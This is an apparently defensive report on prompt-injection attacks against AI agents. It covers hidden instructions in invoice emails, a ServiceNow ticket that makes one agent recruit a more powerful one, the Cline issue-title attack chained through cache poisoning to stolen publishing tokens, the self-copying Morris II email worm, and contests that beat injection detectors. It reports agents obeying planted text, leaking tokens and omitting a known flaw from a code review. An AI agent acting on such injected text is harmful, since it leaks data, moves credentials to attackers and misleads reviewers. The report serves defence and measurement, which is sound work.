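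The last part of the SearchLeak attack closely resembles EchoLeak, including its use of a Microsoft service on the approved list. The attacks begin differently, so different defences apply. In EchoLeak the attacker's text arrived in an email from outside the company, so a system that kept outside mail apart from internal documents might have prevented the leak. In SearchLeak the text reached Copilot as if the user had typed it, so labelling incoming mail as untrusted would not have helped. Training employees to inspect links might help a little, although the SearchLeak link did go where it appeared to go. Cleaning Copilot's answer before the browser displayed any of it would have stopped the image request. Microsoft has patched the SearchLeak flaw (CVE-2026-42824).

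### The invoices of October 2026

Researchers built all the attacks on AI assistants described above. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sublime Security observed criminals trying something similar on 22 October 2026. The visible part of their emails was conventional invoice fraud. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company. They included an invoice for around $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity supplier, a fake earlier email exchange, and a 10% discount that was about to expire.

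This kind of fraud is common even without an attack on an AI system. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The campaign used a forged thread and a fabricated invoice, and its templates showed signs of having been written with generative AI.

The October emails added an instruction in invisible characters for any agent that might read the mailbox. The agent was to forward the email, with the PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own company. This request was more modest than those in the attacks above, because the agent wouldn't have to steal anything, invent a payment or contact a stranger. Sending invoices to accounts payable may well be part of its job.

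An assistant that obeyed could still help the fraud considerably. An invoice from an unknown sender would reach the accounts department from the financial controller's mailbox, and a colleague might take that as approval. If the address fed an automated intake process like the hypothetical invoice workflow, another model might process the invoice next. A ban on forwarding to outside addresses wouldn't prevent this, because the message would stay inside the company. It is unclear whether the address existed at any of the targets. The attacker appears to have researched the targets and included a variation of the financial controller's username in the address.

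No agent is known to have obeyed the hidden instructions in these emails. Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report it. A model that repeats the instruction in a summary has processed it but hasn't forwarded anything, so these tests don't show how an agent with permission to forward mail would have behaved.

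Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls this kind of attack "direct" because it tells an agent to act, although the usual term is "indirect". Almost all the injections Scholten and Filar had seen by June were aimed at filters. The October emails may be an early sign that criminals are starting to target agents that can act, but one campaign is too little to establish a trend.

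## How does one manipulated step reach a company's other systems?

The senders of the October 2026 invoices only needed an agent to forward a message, not to pay anyone. A step with few permissions can still be useful to an attacker, because companies connect their automated systems to one another. An agent may be able to call another agent that has more permissions. A minor workflow may share storage or credentials with an important one, and one system may read text that another writes.

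### A help-desk ticket that recruits a second agent

Many large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT problems and other internal requests. When an employee opens a ticket, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can categorise it, summarise it or update related records. In November 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, showed how an employee with few permissions could use a ticket to reach records they weren't allowed to open.

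Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He set up an ordinary user account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to open a ticket. In it, he instructed any agent that read the ticket to copy in the description of a second, confidential ticket, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so itself.

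Nothing happened until the administrator used the first agent on the ticket. That agent enlisted the more powerful one, and the text of the confidential ticket ended up in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system set up to send mail, to email record contents to an outsider. He gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

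Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- Both language models that customers could choose for these agents supported "agent discovery", the feature that lets one agent find and call another.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if a customer published them to the same channel, and agents can call only members of their own team.
- ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

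By default, the agents also ran with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, here the administrator. The ticket's author had none of those permissions, so this was another confused deputy problem. The categorising agent's short list of tools gave little protection, because it could also use the tools of every other agent on its team.

ServiceNow told Costello that all this was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. In The Hacker News, Costello called the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", and said that companies that haven't examined their configurations closely are probably already at risk.

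Whether a vendor classifies a behaviour as a flaw or as intended determines who has to act. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that AppOmni also found a conventional flaw in ServiceNow's AI products in October 2025, which could have let someone without a login impersonate a user. ServiceNow accepted that this was a flaw and had fixed it on most of the systems it hosts by the end of the month. A vendor does not patch behaviour it considers intended, so each customer has to find and change the settings.

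AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of misuse, but its own report somewhat weakens the case against the defaults. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, and a setting that forces supervised tools to run unsupervised is off by default. The three defaults therefore allow recruitment but may not be enough to complete the attack. AppOmni still has the stronger argument, because an administrator who publishes two agents to one channel has little reason to suspect that this also lets each use the other's tools, and better documentation would help only administrators who read it.

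### A customer-service agent with access to the records

An attacker doesn't need a second agent if the first one already connects the outside world to a valuable system. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on such an agent. Microsoft had promoted Copilot Studio with a video of a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. According to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025), this agent dealt with customers on its own and searched internal knowledge bases and data systems for answers.

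Zenity built a replica of a Copilot Studio agent and emailed it a prompt injection. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the agent emailed customer data back to the attacker. The data came from Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, and Mitchell reports that the agent gave out complete records. Microsoft has since patched the problem.

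Zenity attacked a replica, so no real customer's data leaked, but its test shows a weakness in a design that Microsoft had presented as a good example. The design isn't rare. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that interact with the internet, although this count doesn't show what data each agent can reach.

Researchers continued to find similar flaws after the patch. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes another Copilot Studio agent that disclosed several customers' records after a simple injection. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security used public forms to extract corporate data from both Copilot Studio and Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Microsoft and Salesforce patched those flaws too.

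### From a bug report to a software release

At Cline, a manipulated agent probably reached the company's release system through a cache, which is not usually counted among an agent's tools. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered each new issue on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) agree that a wildcard setting let anyone with a GitHub account start the workflow, that the workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt, and that Claude could run shell commands.

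The developers had taken some precautions. The workflow could read the code and edit issues, but it couldn't change the code, and it held none of the credentials for publishing Cline. The only secret directly within reach was the key that paid for Claude. An attacker could still get from there to the publishing credentials in four steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title leads Claude to install a software package the attacker has prepared. Installing the package runs the attacker's code.
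2. That code tampers with the repository's cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves later runs from fetching them again. On GitHub, any workflow running on a project's main branch can use this cache, even if its author never intended it to. The code can't overwrite existing entries. But GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds 10 GB, so the code can force them out with junk and save altered packages in their place.
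3. At around 2 a.m. UTC, a second workflow builds and publishes the nightly test version of Cline. It restores the altered packages from the cache and runs the attacker's code.
4. The nightly workflow holds publishing tokens, which work like passwords for the sites that distribute Cline. The code sends them to the attacker.

The workflow for production releases didn't use the cache, but the nightly tokens could publish production releases too. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie each token to a publisher, and Cline released the nightly and production versions from the same publisher account. The npm registry, which carries Cline's command-line tool, ties each token to a package, and Cline used one package for both versions.

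Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only what looked like an automatic reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun replacing its credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for both marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear there. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked every token.

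At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, the agent that IronCore Labs had tested. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

npm users download the tool around 90,000 times a week, according to an estimate by the security company Socket cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. At an even rate, that would be about 4,300 downloads in those eight hours. GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). That rating is fair for what the release did, since OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the person with the token could have published anything. The nightly workflow also held the tokens for the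 editor extension, which many developers update automatically. Cline, which has a partnership with Snyk, checked every extension release from the period and found none that it hadn't authorised.

### How much of the Cline chain is established

Khan confirmed the first step only on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran his code in every attempt. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) provides other evidence from an AI-assisted search of a public archive of GitHub activity.

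| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title can make Claude run an outsider's code | Khan demonstrated it on a copy of the repository |
| Someone tried this on the real repository | Bargury recovered the deleted issue from the archive |
| The attacker's code altered the cache | Inferred from unusual failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February |
| The nightly workflow leaked the npm token | Inferred. Cline explains how it could have happened, not how it did |
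| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the exposed token | Cline confirmed it |
| The person who opened the issue also published the release | Inferred |

The recovered issue dates from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. It came from an account whose name looked almost identical to "github-actions", and its wording closely followed Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a copy of the repository that was public at the time, so anyone watching his activity could have found them. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed its title to "user error".

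Bargury attributes both the theft and the release to this account with high confidence. He thinks its owner was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the account had just been probing another company's test repository for bug hunters. This is plausible, but the archive doesn't show what happened inside Cline's workflows. Bargury also dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue appeared, but the token couldn't have leaked by the route he describes until the next nightly run, normally about 22 hours later.

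Khan is more cautious, calling the issue workflow the most obvious way in but not a certain one. The cache failures matched the traces left by a tool he had published for this kind of attack. So a prompt injection very likely led to the release, though nobody has published a record of the steps in between.

### Testing whole workflows

Khan could hardly have tested the remaining steps on Cline's own repository without carrying out the attack. GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised, avoids this problem by running each attack in a throwaway repository. It then checks what changed, such as whether a token has appeared in a public comment. An attack that makes an agent overlook a flaw in code leaves no such trace, so in those cases a language model graded the agent's review and the researchers checked each grade.

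Researchers tried 11 attacks on workflows built around products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks succeeded in 15 of 23 tests, and at least one serious attack worked against each company's product. In one test, the text of an issue led Cline's agent to list the repository owner's private projects in a reply visible to anyone who could read the issue.

Another attack exploited the standard GitHub component that nearly every workflow starts with to download the project's code. By default, this component also saves the repository's access token in a settings file for later steps to use, which is safe as long as those steps do only what their author wrote. In this attack, a later step ran OpenAI's Codex on the older GPT-4o mini, and a hostile pull request description got the agent to read the file and post the token in a public comment.

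Researchers usually test agents in simulations, where a program imitates the tools and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues checked whether such tests would have caught these attacks by running 69 attack variants both live and in three established simulators. Fourteen succeeded live. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14 and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 69 would fail. Although they missed every successful attack, they agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (80% against 74%) because most of the attacks failed live.

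None of the three was designed for GitHub workflows. A simulator that included the saved token would presumably have done better, but whoever builds it has to know about the token. A company that tests its invoice agent against a mock accounting system has the same problem with anything it left out of the mock.

The same attack on the same model can also succeed on one platform and fail on another. Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal a token from Claude Code through the description of a pull request, five times on each of three platforms. Every attempt failed on GitHub and GitLab, and every attempt succeeded on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same authority as the project's own instructions, but they didn't check.

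They also measured how well several defences stopped the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the access token | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, which can hold instructions for the agent | 3 | 4 |
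| The three defences above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four together | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge code | 9 | 4 |

Not saving the token is the only defence that has no drawback. Running the agent only for trusted authors stops every attack in this test, but it does so by refusing to serve anyone else. Two attacks got past the first three defences. One uses a very long description to raise the owner's model bill by about $1.11 per pull request. The other gets the agent to approve flawed code without misusing any tool.

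In the last row, an agent that can't merge code can't put a flaw into the product by itself, but it can still write a favourable review. In one test, a pull request contained a security module with a subtle weakness, along with a file of instructions stating that another team reviewed such code. Claude flagged the weakness when the file was absent but left it out of its review when the file was present. A maintainer or another automated step that relies on that review may then let the weakness through.

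These figures cover nine selected attacks and exclude workflows in which a person approves each run. The researchers also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that contributions from outsiders could reach its secrets. Some projects use that setup, but it is not the one Google supplied.

### When one system's output is another's input

Tickets, like favourable reviews, are output that someone else acts on. SecurityWeek reports a demonstration by Zenity in which the coding tool Cursor could read tickets from Jira, a system software teams use to organise their work. A hostile ticket could contain instructions for Cursor's agent to collect credentials and send them to an attacker.

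Strangers normally can't open tickets in a company's Jira, but some companies' mail systems automatically turn incoming messages into tickets, so an attacker doesn't have to be an insider. Zenity found hundreds of such setups. Ordinary software copies the text into the ticket, so no model has to make a mistake at that stage. The developer's agent then reads what looks like an internal ticket.

Error logs can also carry commands to a model. Isbarov and colleagues examined a setup in which Claude repairs software that has failed its tests. One workflow runs the tests and writes a log, and a second gives the log to Claude with an instruction to carry out any deployment steps it mentions. Whoever writes a test chooses the message it prints when it fails, and can therefore put commands into the log. In all five runs, Claude followed such a message and moved the label for an official release to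 code that nobody had reviewed.

Those runs used the repository owner's account. When the researchers repeated the attack from an outsider's account, the second workflow never started, so they dropped the attack from their results. The workflow checks a field in the event data that GitHub leaves empty when a change comes from an outside copy of the project. This check kept outsiders from triggering the workflow, but a developer who rewrote it for another reason could easily remove that protection.

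In these examples, the hostile text gets one step further than its author could have sent it directly. A worm keeps spreading because each system it reaches passes it to others. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built one for email assistants and described it in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

Like Copilot in the EchoLeak attack, the researchers' assistants retrieved stored emails that seemed relevant and added them to the model's prompt, in this case to draft replies. The attacker's email contains text that leads the model, when it later drafts a reply, to include private information from the other retrieved emails and a copy of the hostile text. Another person's assistant receives and stores that reply, and when it retrieves the message to draft its own reply, the process repeats. Nobody has to click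 on anything. In a variant, the researchers hid the instructions in an image.

This was a laboratory demonstration in which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote the assistants themselves, used models from around the start of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and released nothing onto real mail systems. It shows that injected text can copy itself from one assistant to the next, but not that it would keep spreading among real users.

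A simple model borrowed from epidemiology gives an idea of what an outbreak would need. Let n be the number of people a compromised assistant writes to before someone cleans it up, r the share of those replies for which it retrieves the hostile email, c the chance that the model then copies the text, and v the share of recipients whose own assistant is vulnerable to it. Each compromised assistant then compromises on average

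R = n × r × c × v

others, and the worm spreads only if R is greater than 1. Suppose an assistant writes to 40 people, retrieves the email for 10% of the replies and copies the text half the time. If only one recipient in ten has a vulnerable assistant, R is 0.2 and the worm soon dies out. If all 40 are colleagues who use the same product, v is 1 and R is 2. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a worm of this kind would do better inside one company than between companies. If people read each draft before sending it, some will notice the copied text, which lowers c.

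As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an email injection spreading by itself outside a laboratory. The closest criminal example is the October 2026 invoice campaign. A forwarded email can include the original's hidden text, so a second agent might have read the same instruction. But the instruction named only one destination within the company, so the injection would have spread no further.

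In 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm packages without needing a language model. It stole npm tokens from developers and used them to publish infected versions of the developers' other packages. The token that Cline failed to revoke was of the same kind, so a prompt injection that runs only once could still start a worm that spreads through stolen tokens.

### Two reviews that both pass

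Suppose the hypothetical company restricts its invoice workflow so that the model can no longer change bank details or make payments. It can only add a note to the supplier's record, such as "asks for purchase order numbers on all correspondence". A reviewer finds that strangers can influence the notes but that a note can't move money, and approves the workflow. A separate agent helps finance staff prepare payments and reads the supplier's record first. A second reviewer approves this agent because, although it can move money, only finance staff can start it.

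Each reviewer answered their own question correctly, but a stranger can now write a note that the payment agent will read. Cline's two workflows would have passed the same kind of review, because strangers could start only the one that answered issues, and only the nightly one could publish. Neither workflow's description mentioned the cache, and the production release looked safe because it didn't use the cache.

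Specialised tools also tend to cover only part of the problem. Snyk points out that a scanner for prompt injection won't detect a poisoned cache, and that guides to securing release systems don't cover attacks written in ordinary language. Cline's engineers could have passed either kind of check and still been vulnerable.

The rules for following taint, described earlier, can find such routes if the graph extends beyond a single workflow. In the invoice example, data flows from the email to the note and from the note to the payment agent's prompt:

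email ⇝ note ⇝ prompt

Rule 2 carries the taint along both arrows, and rule 3 flags a prompt-to-agent path. An analysis that stops at the edge of each workflow misses the second arrow. A large company can look for such links by listing the places that several workflows share, such as caches, ticket queues, customer records, agent teams and credentials, and recording who can write to each and what reads from it. This is more practical than checking every pair of workflows by hand, since even 20 workflows make 380 ordered pairs.

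Such a list also goes out of date even when no one edits a workflow. Until November 2025, GitHub removed excess cache entries once every 24 hours. It then began removing them immediately, which made it much easier to replace entries within a single run. When a ServiceNow customer published another agent to a channel, every agent already there could become able to use the new agent's tools.

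## Do better models, filters and human approval stop these attacks?

A model that resists injection, a detector in front of it, and a person who must approve each action before it runs can each stop many attacks. Setting up these defenses is also quicker than tracing every route between a company's systems. But an attacker can often try again, and a reviewer can judge only what the screen shows.

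### What developers report about their models

Developers test new models against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. The trend is mostly encouraging. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's scores for another GPT-6 model as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The lower score is the more relevant one for a company that processes outside mail. If it is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 worked.

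Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to their system card, Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same system card, reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to earlier failures, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

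The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat compares results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* does the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models date from February 2026. "Safeguards" are extra protections around the model.

| Model and setting | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
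| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Sonnet 4.6, operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 8% | 50% with no limit on attempts |

Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0.0% in coding. Neither setting is a mailbox, so a company can't use this table to estimate the risk to its invoice agent.

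### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4. It tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work, and added hostile material modelled on attacks its own researchers had found. The attacks are designed to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor says its scoring is deterministic, meaning fixed checks decide whether an attack succeeded.

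| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The average was 34.9% across the 21 models in the original test. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the ranking.

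The fall from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. Grok improved even more between two versions, though the earlier one did very badly. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Claude Opus 5, so a company can't assume each new release will be safer.

The ranking of the best models is less certain than it looks. The published percentages all fit 210 runs per model, in which case attacks would have succeeded five times against Gemini 4 Carbon, 16 times against GPT-6 Astra and 21 times against Claude Fable 5.2. The five-run gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be chance. Repeated runs of one test case tend to end the same way, so if PromptArmor ran the same cases several times, as its notes suggest, the real uncertainty is probably larger than the margins of error.

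PromptArmor works in AI security and vendor risk, so it benefits commercially when companies worry about their models. It presents the benchmark's high success rates as a selling point and criticises other tests for using old attacks that no longer work on the best models. Choosing attacks that work is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the rates a poor guide to the share of hostile emails that would succeed in an ordinary mailbox.

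### One model, two very different rates

Of the false fault reports that Wu and colleagues sent to their mail agents, 72.5% succeeded against GPT-5.2. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), only 2% of attack emails succeeded against the same model. Both tests tried to make an email agent misuse its tools. But Wu and colleagues designed their attack around a particular weakness, while the 2% comes from 500 texts that another model wrote in a single pass, without using failed attempts to improve them.

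Standard tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in standard tests for agents, but 22.8% of the time when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attack emails that people had written for a public contest. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from under 5% to 32%. The standard tests rely on a few hundred attacks built from templates, and a developer can end up training a model to resist those templates.

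Attack success rates also depend on what the tester counts as a success and how many attempts the attacker gets. One test counts any call to the mail tool, while another requires the right recipient and the right content. Some tests allow one attempt at each task, and others allow 200. In Anthropic's coding tests, the rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8, which could mean that the model became weaker or that the attack became stronger. A company choosing between two models needs results from the same test, with the same attacks and number of attempts, preferably on its own workflow.

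### Two hundred attempts

Even an accurate rate can mislead if it describes a single attempt. Let p be the chance that one hostile email succeeds and n the number of emails the attacker sends. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that fails against 0.5% of attacks has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of failing at least once in 200 independent attempts. Keeping that risk to 2% would require a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

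An invoice mailbox accepts mail from anyone, and if it runs unattended, 199 failed attempts may go unnoticed. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, argues that AI has also changed the economics of attacks, because an agent can try thousands of routes and abandon those that fail at little cost.

Public contests show how a low success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers on Gray Swan's platform succeeded in about one chat in 25 but eventually broke every agent. Towards AI describes a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. They broke nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts. Those models are old now, and contestants who chat with an agent can see its answers and adjust, which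 a stranger who emails an invoice usually can't. AI developers still find such contests useful, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write a paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) about one devoted to indirect injection.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model reacts to a given email the same way every time, sending 200 copies doesn't raise the risk above the 0.5% for a single copy. When some targets are much harder than others, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the average rate. In the Opus 4.6 results, for example, the first attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

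Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who has practised on a private copy of the workflow may need only one live attempt. A text that works on one model may also work on another. Zou reports that 15 to 50% of attacks carried over between models.

Detection changes the calculation more than a slightly better model would. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

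p / (p + (1 − p)d).

This is about 9% when p is 0.5% and d is only 5%, however many emails the attacker sends. But blocking an attacker for good is hard, because someone with 50 other addresses can keep sending. The company may have to pause the workflow or require approval for all new senders until it understands the attack. An attacker can also send one email to each of 200 companies. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker again has a 63% chance of at least one success, and no company sees more than one attempt.

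### A contest against detectors

A detector checks incoming text for signs of injection before the model acts on it. The usual test is a collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can change the text until it passes. LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft researchers helped organise, let participants do this.

Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant by sending emails to its simulated user. When the user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question, software gave the model the relevant emails. An attack succeeded if the contestant's email was among them, got past the defence and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest version, the message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. Contestants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt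 which of these steps had succeeded.

The contest used four kinds of defence, separately and all together:

- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial classifier, looks for injections in the text itself.
- Spotlighting marks the text of the emails with unusual characters and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.
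- An "LLM judge" is a language model that reads the email and decides whether it contains an attack.

Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to manipulate an assistant by email, in two rounds. In the first round, about 24,000 of roughly 371,000 emails got the assistant to write exactly the message the attacker wanted. Detectors flagged about 21,000 of those, so about 3,000 attempts, less than 1% of the total for that round, succeeded completely.

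| Defence | Teams that beat it in the hardest version (GPT-4o mini) | Average attempts before a team's first success | Attacks detected in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| Combined | 17% | – | 99.8% |

The replay covered first-round attacks that had made the assistant call its mail tool. Its ranges cover different versions of the same detector, and its combined figure leaves out Spotlighting, which isn't a detector. The average numbers of attempts leave out teams that never succeeded, and the number varied widely among the teams that did.

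A detector caught 99.4% of a fixed collection of emails, most of them written to beat some other defence. But about a third of the teams that tried to beat the judge in the hardest version succeeded. A high score on a fixed collection therefore doesn't show that a detector will stop attackers who keep trying. Zou likewise says that tests with fixed attacks create a false sense of security.

The text classifier did worst, and since it was Microsoft's own product, the organisers had no commercial reason to exaggerate its weakness. The attacks were hard to detect because they could resemble ordinary office mail. One successful email read like a hurried note from a colleague whose boss was angry, asking the reader to send a confirmation as agreed and promising pizza and beer in return. In the second round, when the organisers also blocked close copies of earlier attacks, later versions were even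 harder to recognise by their wording, and the classifiers detected only 43 to 49% of them on replay.

The combined defences held up much better in the second round. No attempt beat all of them together when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini. The organisers had adapted their defences by changing the detectors, the instructions to the model and the filtering of special characters all at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

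The contest's two models, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3, were small even then. In later tests, better models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on the contest's techniques, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

### What a detector is good for

The contest results are good evidence for combining detectors with other defences. In the first round, 19% of the flagged emails made the assistant call its mail tool, compared with 4% of those the detector missed. Disguising an attack well enough to fool the detector apparently often made it too vague to steer the model. The two defences together therefore let through fewer attacks than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

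Filters don't stop every attack. The false fault reports that Wu and colleagues used got past most detectors and still misled the models more than half the time. EchoLeak's email also got past Microsoft's classifier.

Alarms are at least as useful as blocked emails. The contest had no penalty for failure, so a team could send hundreds of emails until one worked. In a company's mailbox, the same persistence would probably set off dozens of alarms, which raise d in the calculation above if someone reads them and can stop the workflow.

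False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. With the settings used for the replay, the detectors flagged none of the harmless emails in the test, but those emails were synthetic. A detector that flags none of 300 harmless messages could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, or ten false alarms a day in a mailbox that receives 1,000 messages daily. If nine out of ten alarms are invoices with odd formatting, staff will soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

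A detector must also read the same text as the model. One that examines only the body of the email will miss an instruction in the attached PDF, and one that examines only a picture of the page will miss white text that the software still extracts. Even a perfect injection detector would pass the forged bill that openly lists a new account number, because the bill contains no instruction to the model.

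### What a reviewer has to see

A person who must approve an action can catch attacks that got past both the model and the detector. Approval gates are rare in the n8n templates discussed earlier. Adding one to a payment step looks like an easy improvement, but its effectiveness depends largely on what it shows the approver.

Suppose the hypothetical invoice workflow sends a manager a payment to approve, with the explanation that it is the cleaning contractor's monthly bill for £1,840 and matches earlier bills. The manager recognises the contractor and the amount and approves it. The explanation doesn't mention the bank account, so it can all be true even if the money goes to the attacker.

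To make a real decision, the manager needs to see the action itself:

- **The recipient.** For a payment this is the full account number, and for an email the complete address of everyone who will receive it. A display name such as "Accounts" is not enough.
- **The data.** The screen should show the text and attachments that will leave the company, or the old value of a database field next to the new one.
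- **The origin of each value.** "Account number from a PDF received today, replacing one that we confirmed by phone in March" tells the manager where to look.

Ordinary software can assemble this information from the command it is about to run, the existing record and the mail server's log. The language model shouldn't write it, because an attacker who can change the account number in the model's output may also be able to change the explanation. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the payment is genuine.

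The weakness can be stated exactly. Seeing a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by

P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | genuine request).

If a manipulated model writes a reassuring summary as often as one that hasn't been manipulated, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the manager learns nothing from the summary. If the manager calls the contractor on a known number, and an attacker could get a false account confirmed that way only once in 100 times, the ratio is about 1 to 100.

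Forged summaries are already one of the 12 families of attack technique that Abdelnabi and colleagues extracted from the second round of their contest. Gray Swan, which sells testing and monitoring for agents, points out that standard evaluations measure whether an attack succeeds but not whether it goes undetected. An agent that carries out the attacker's instruction and then gives the user a normal answer is more dangerous than one that visibly goes wrong.

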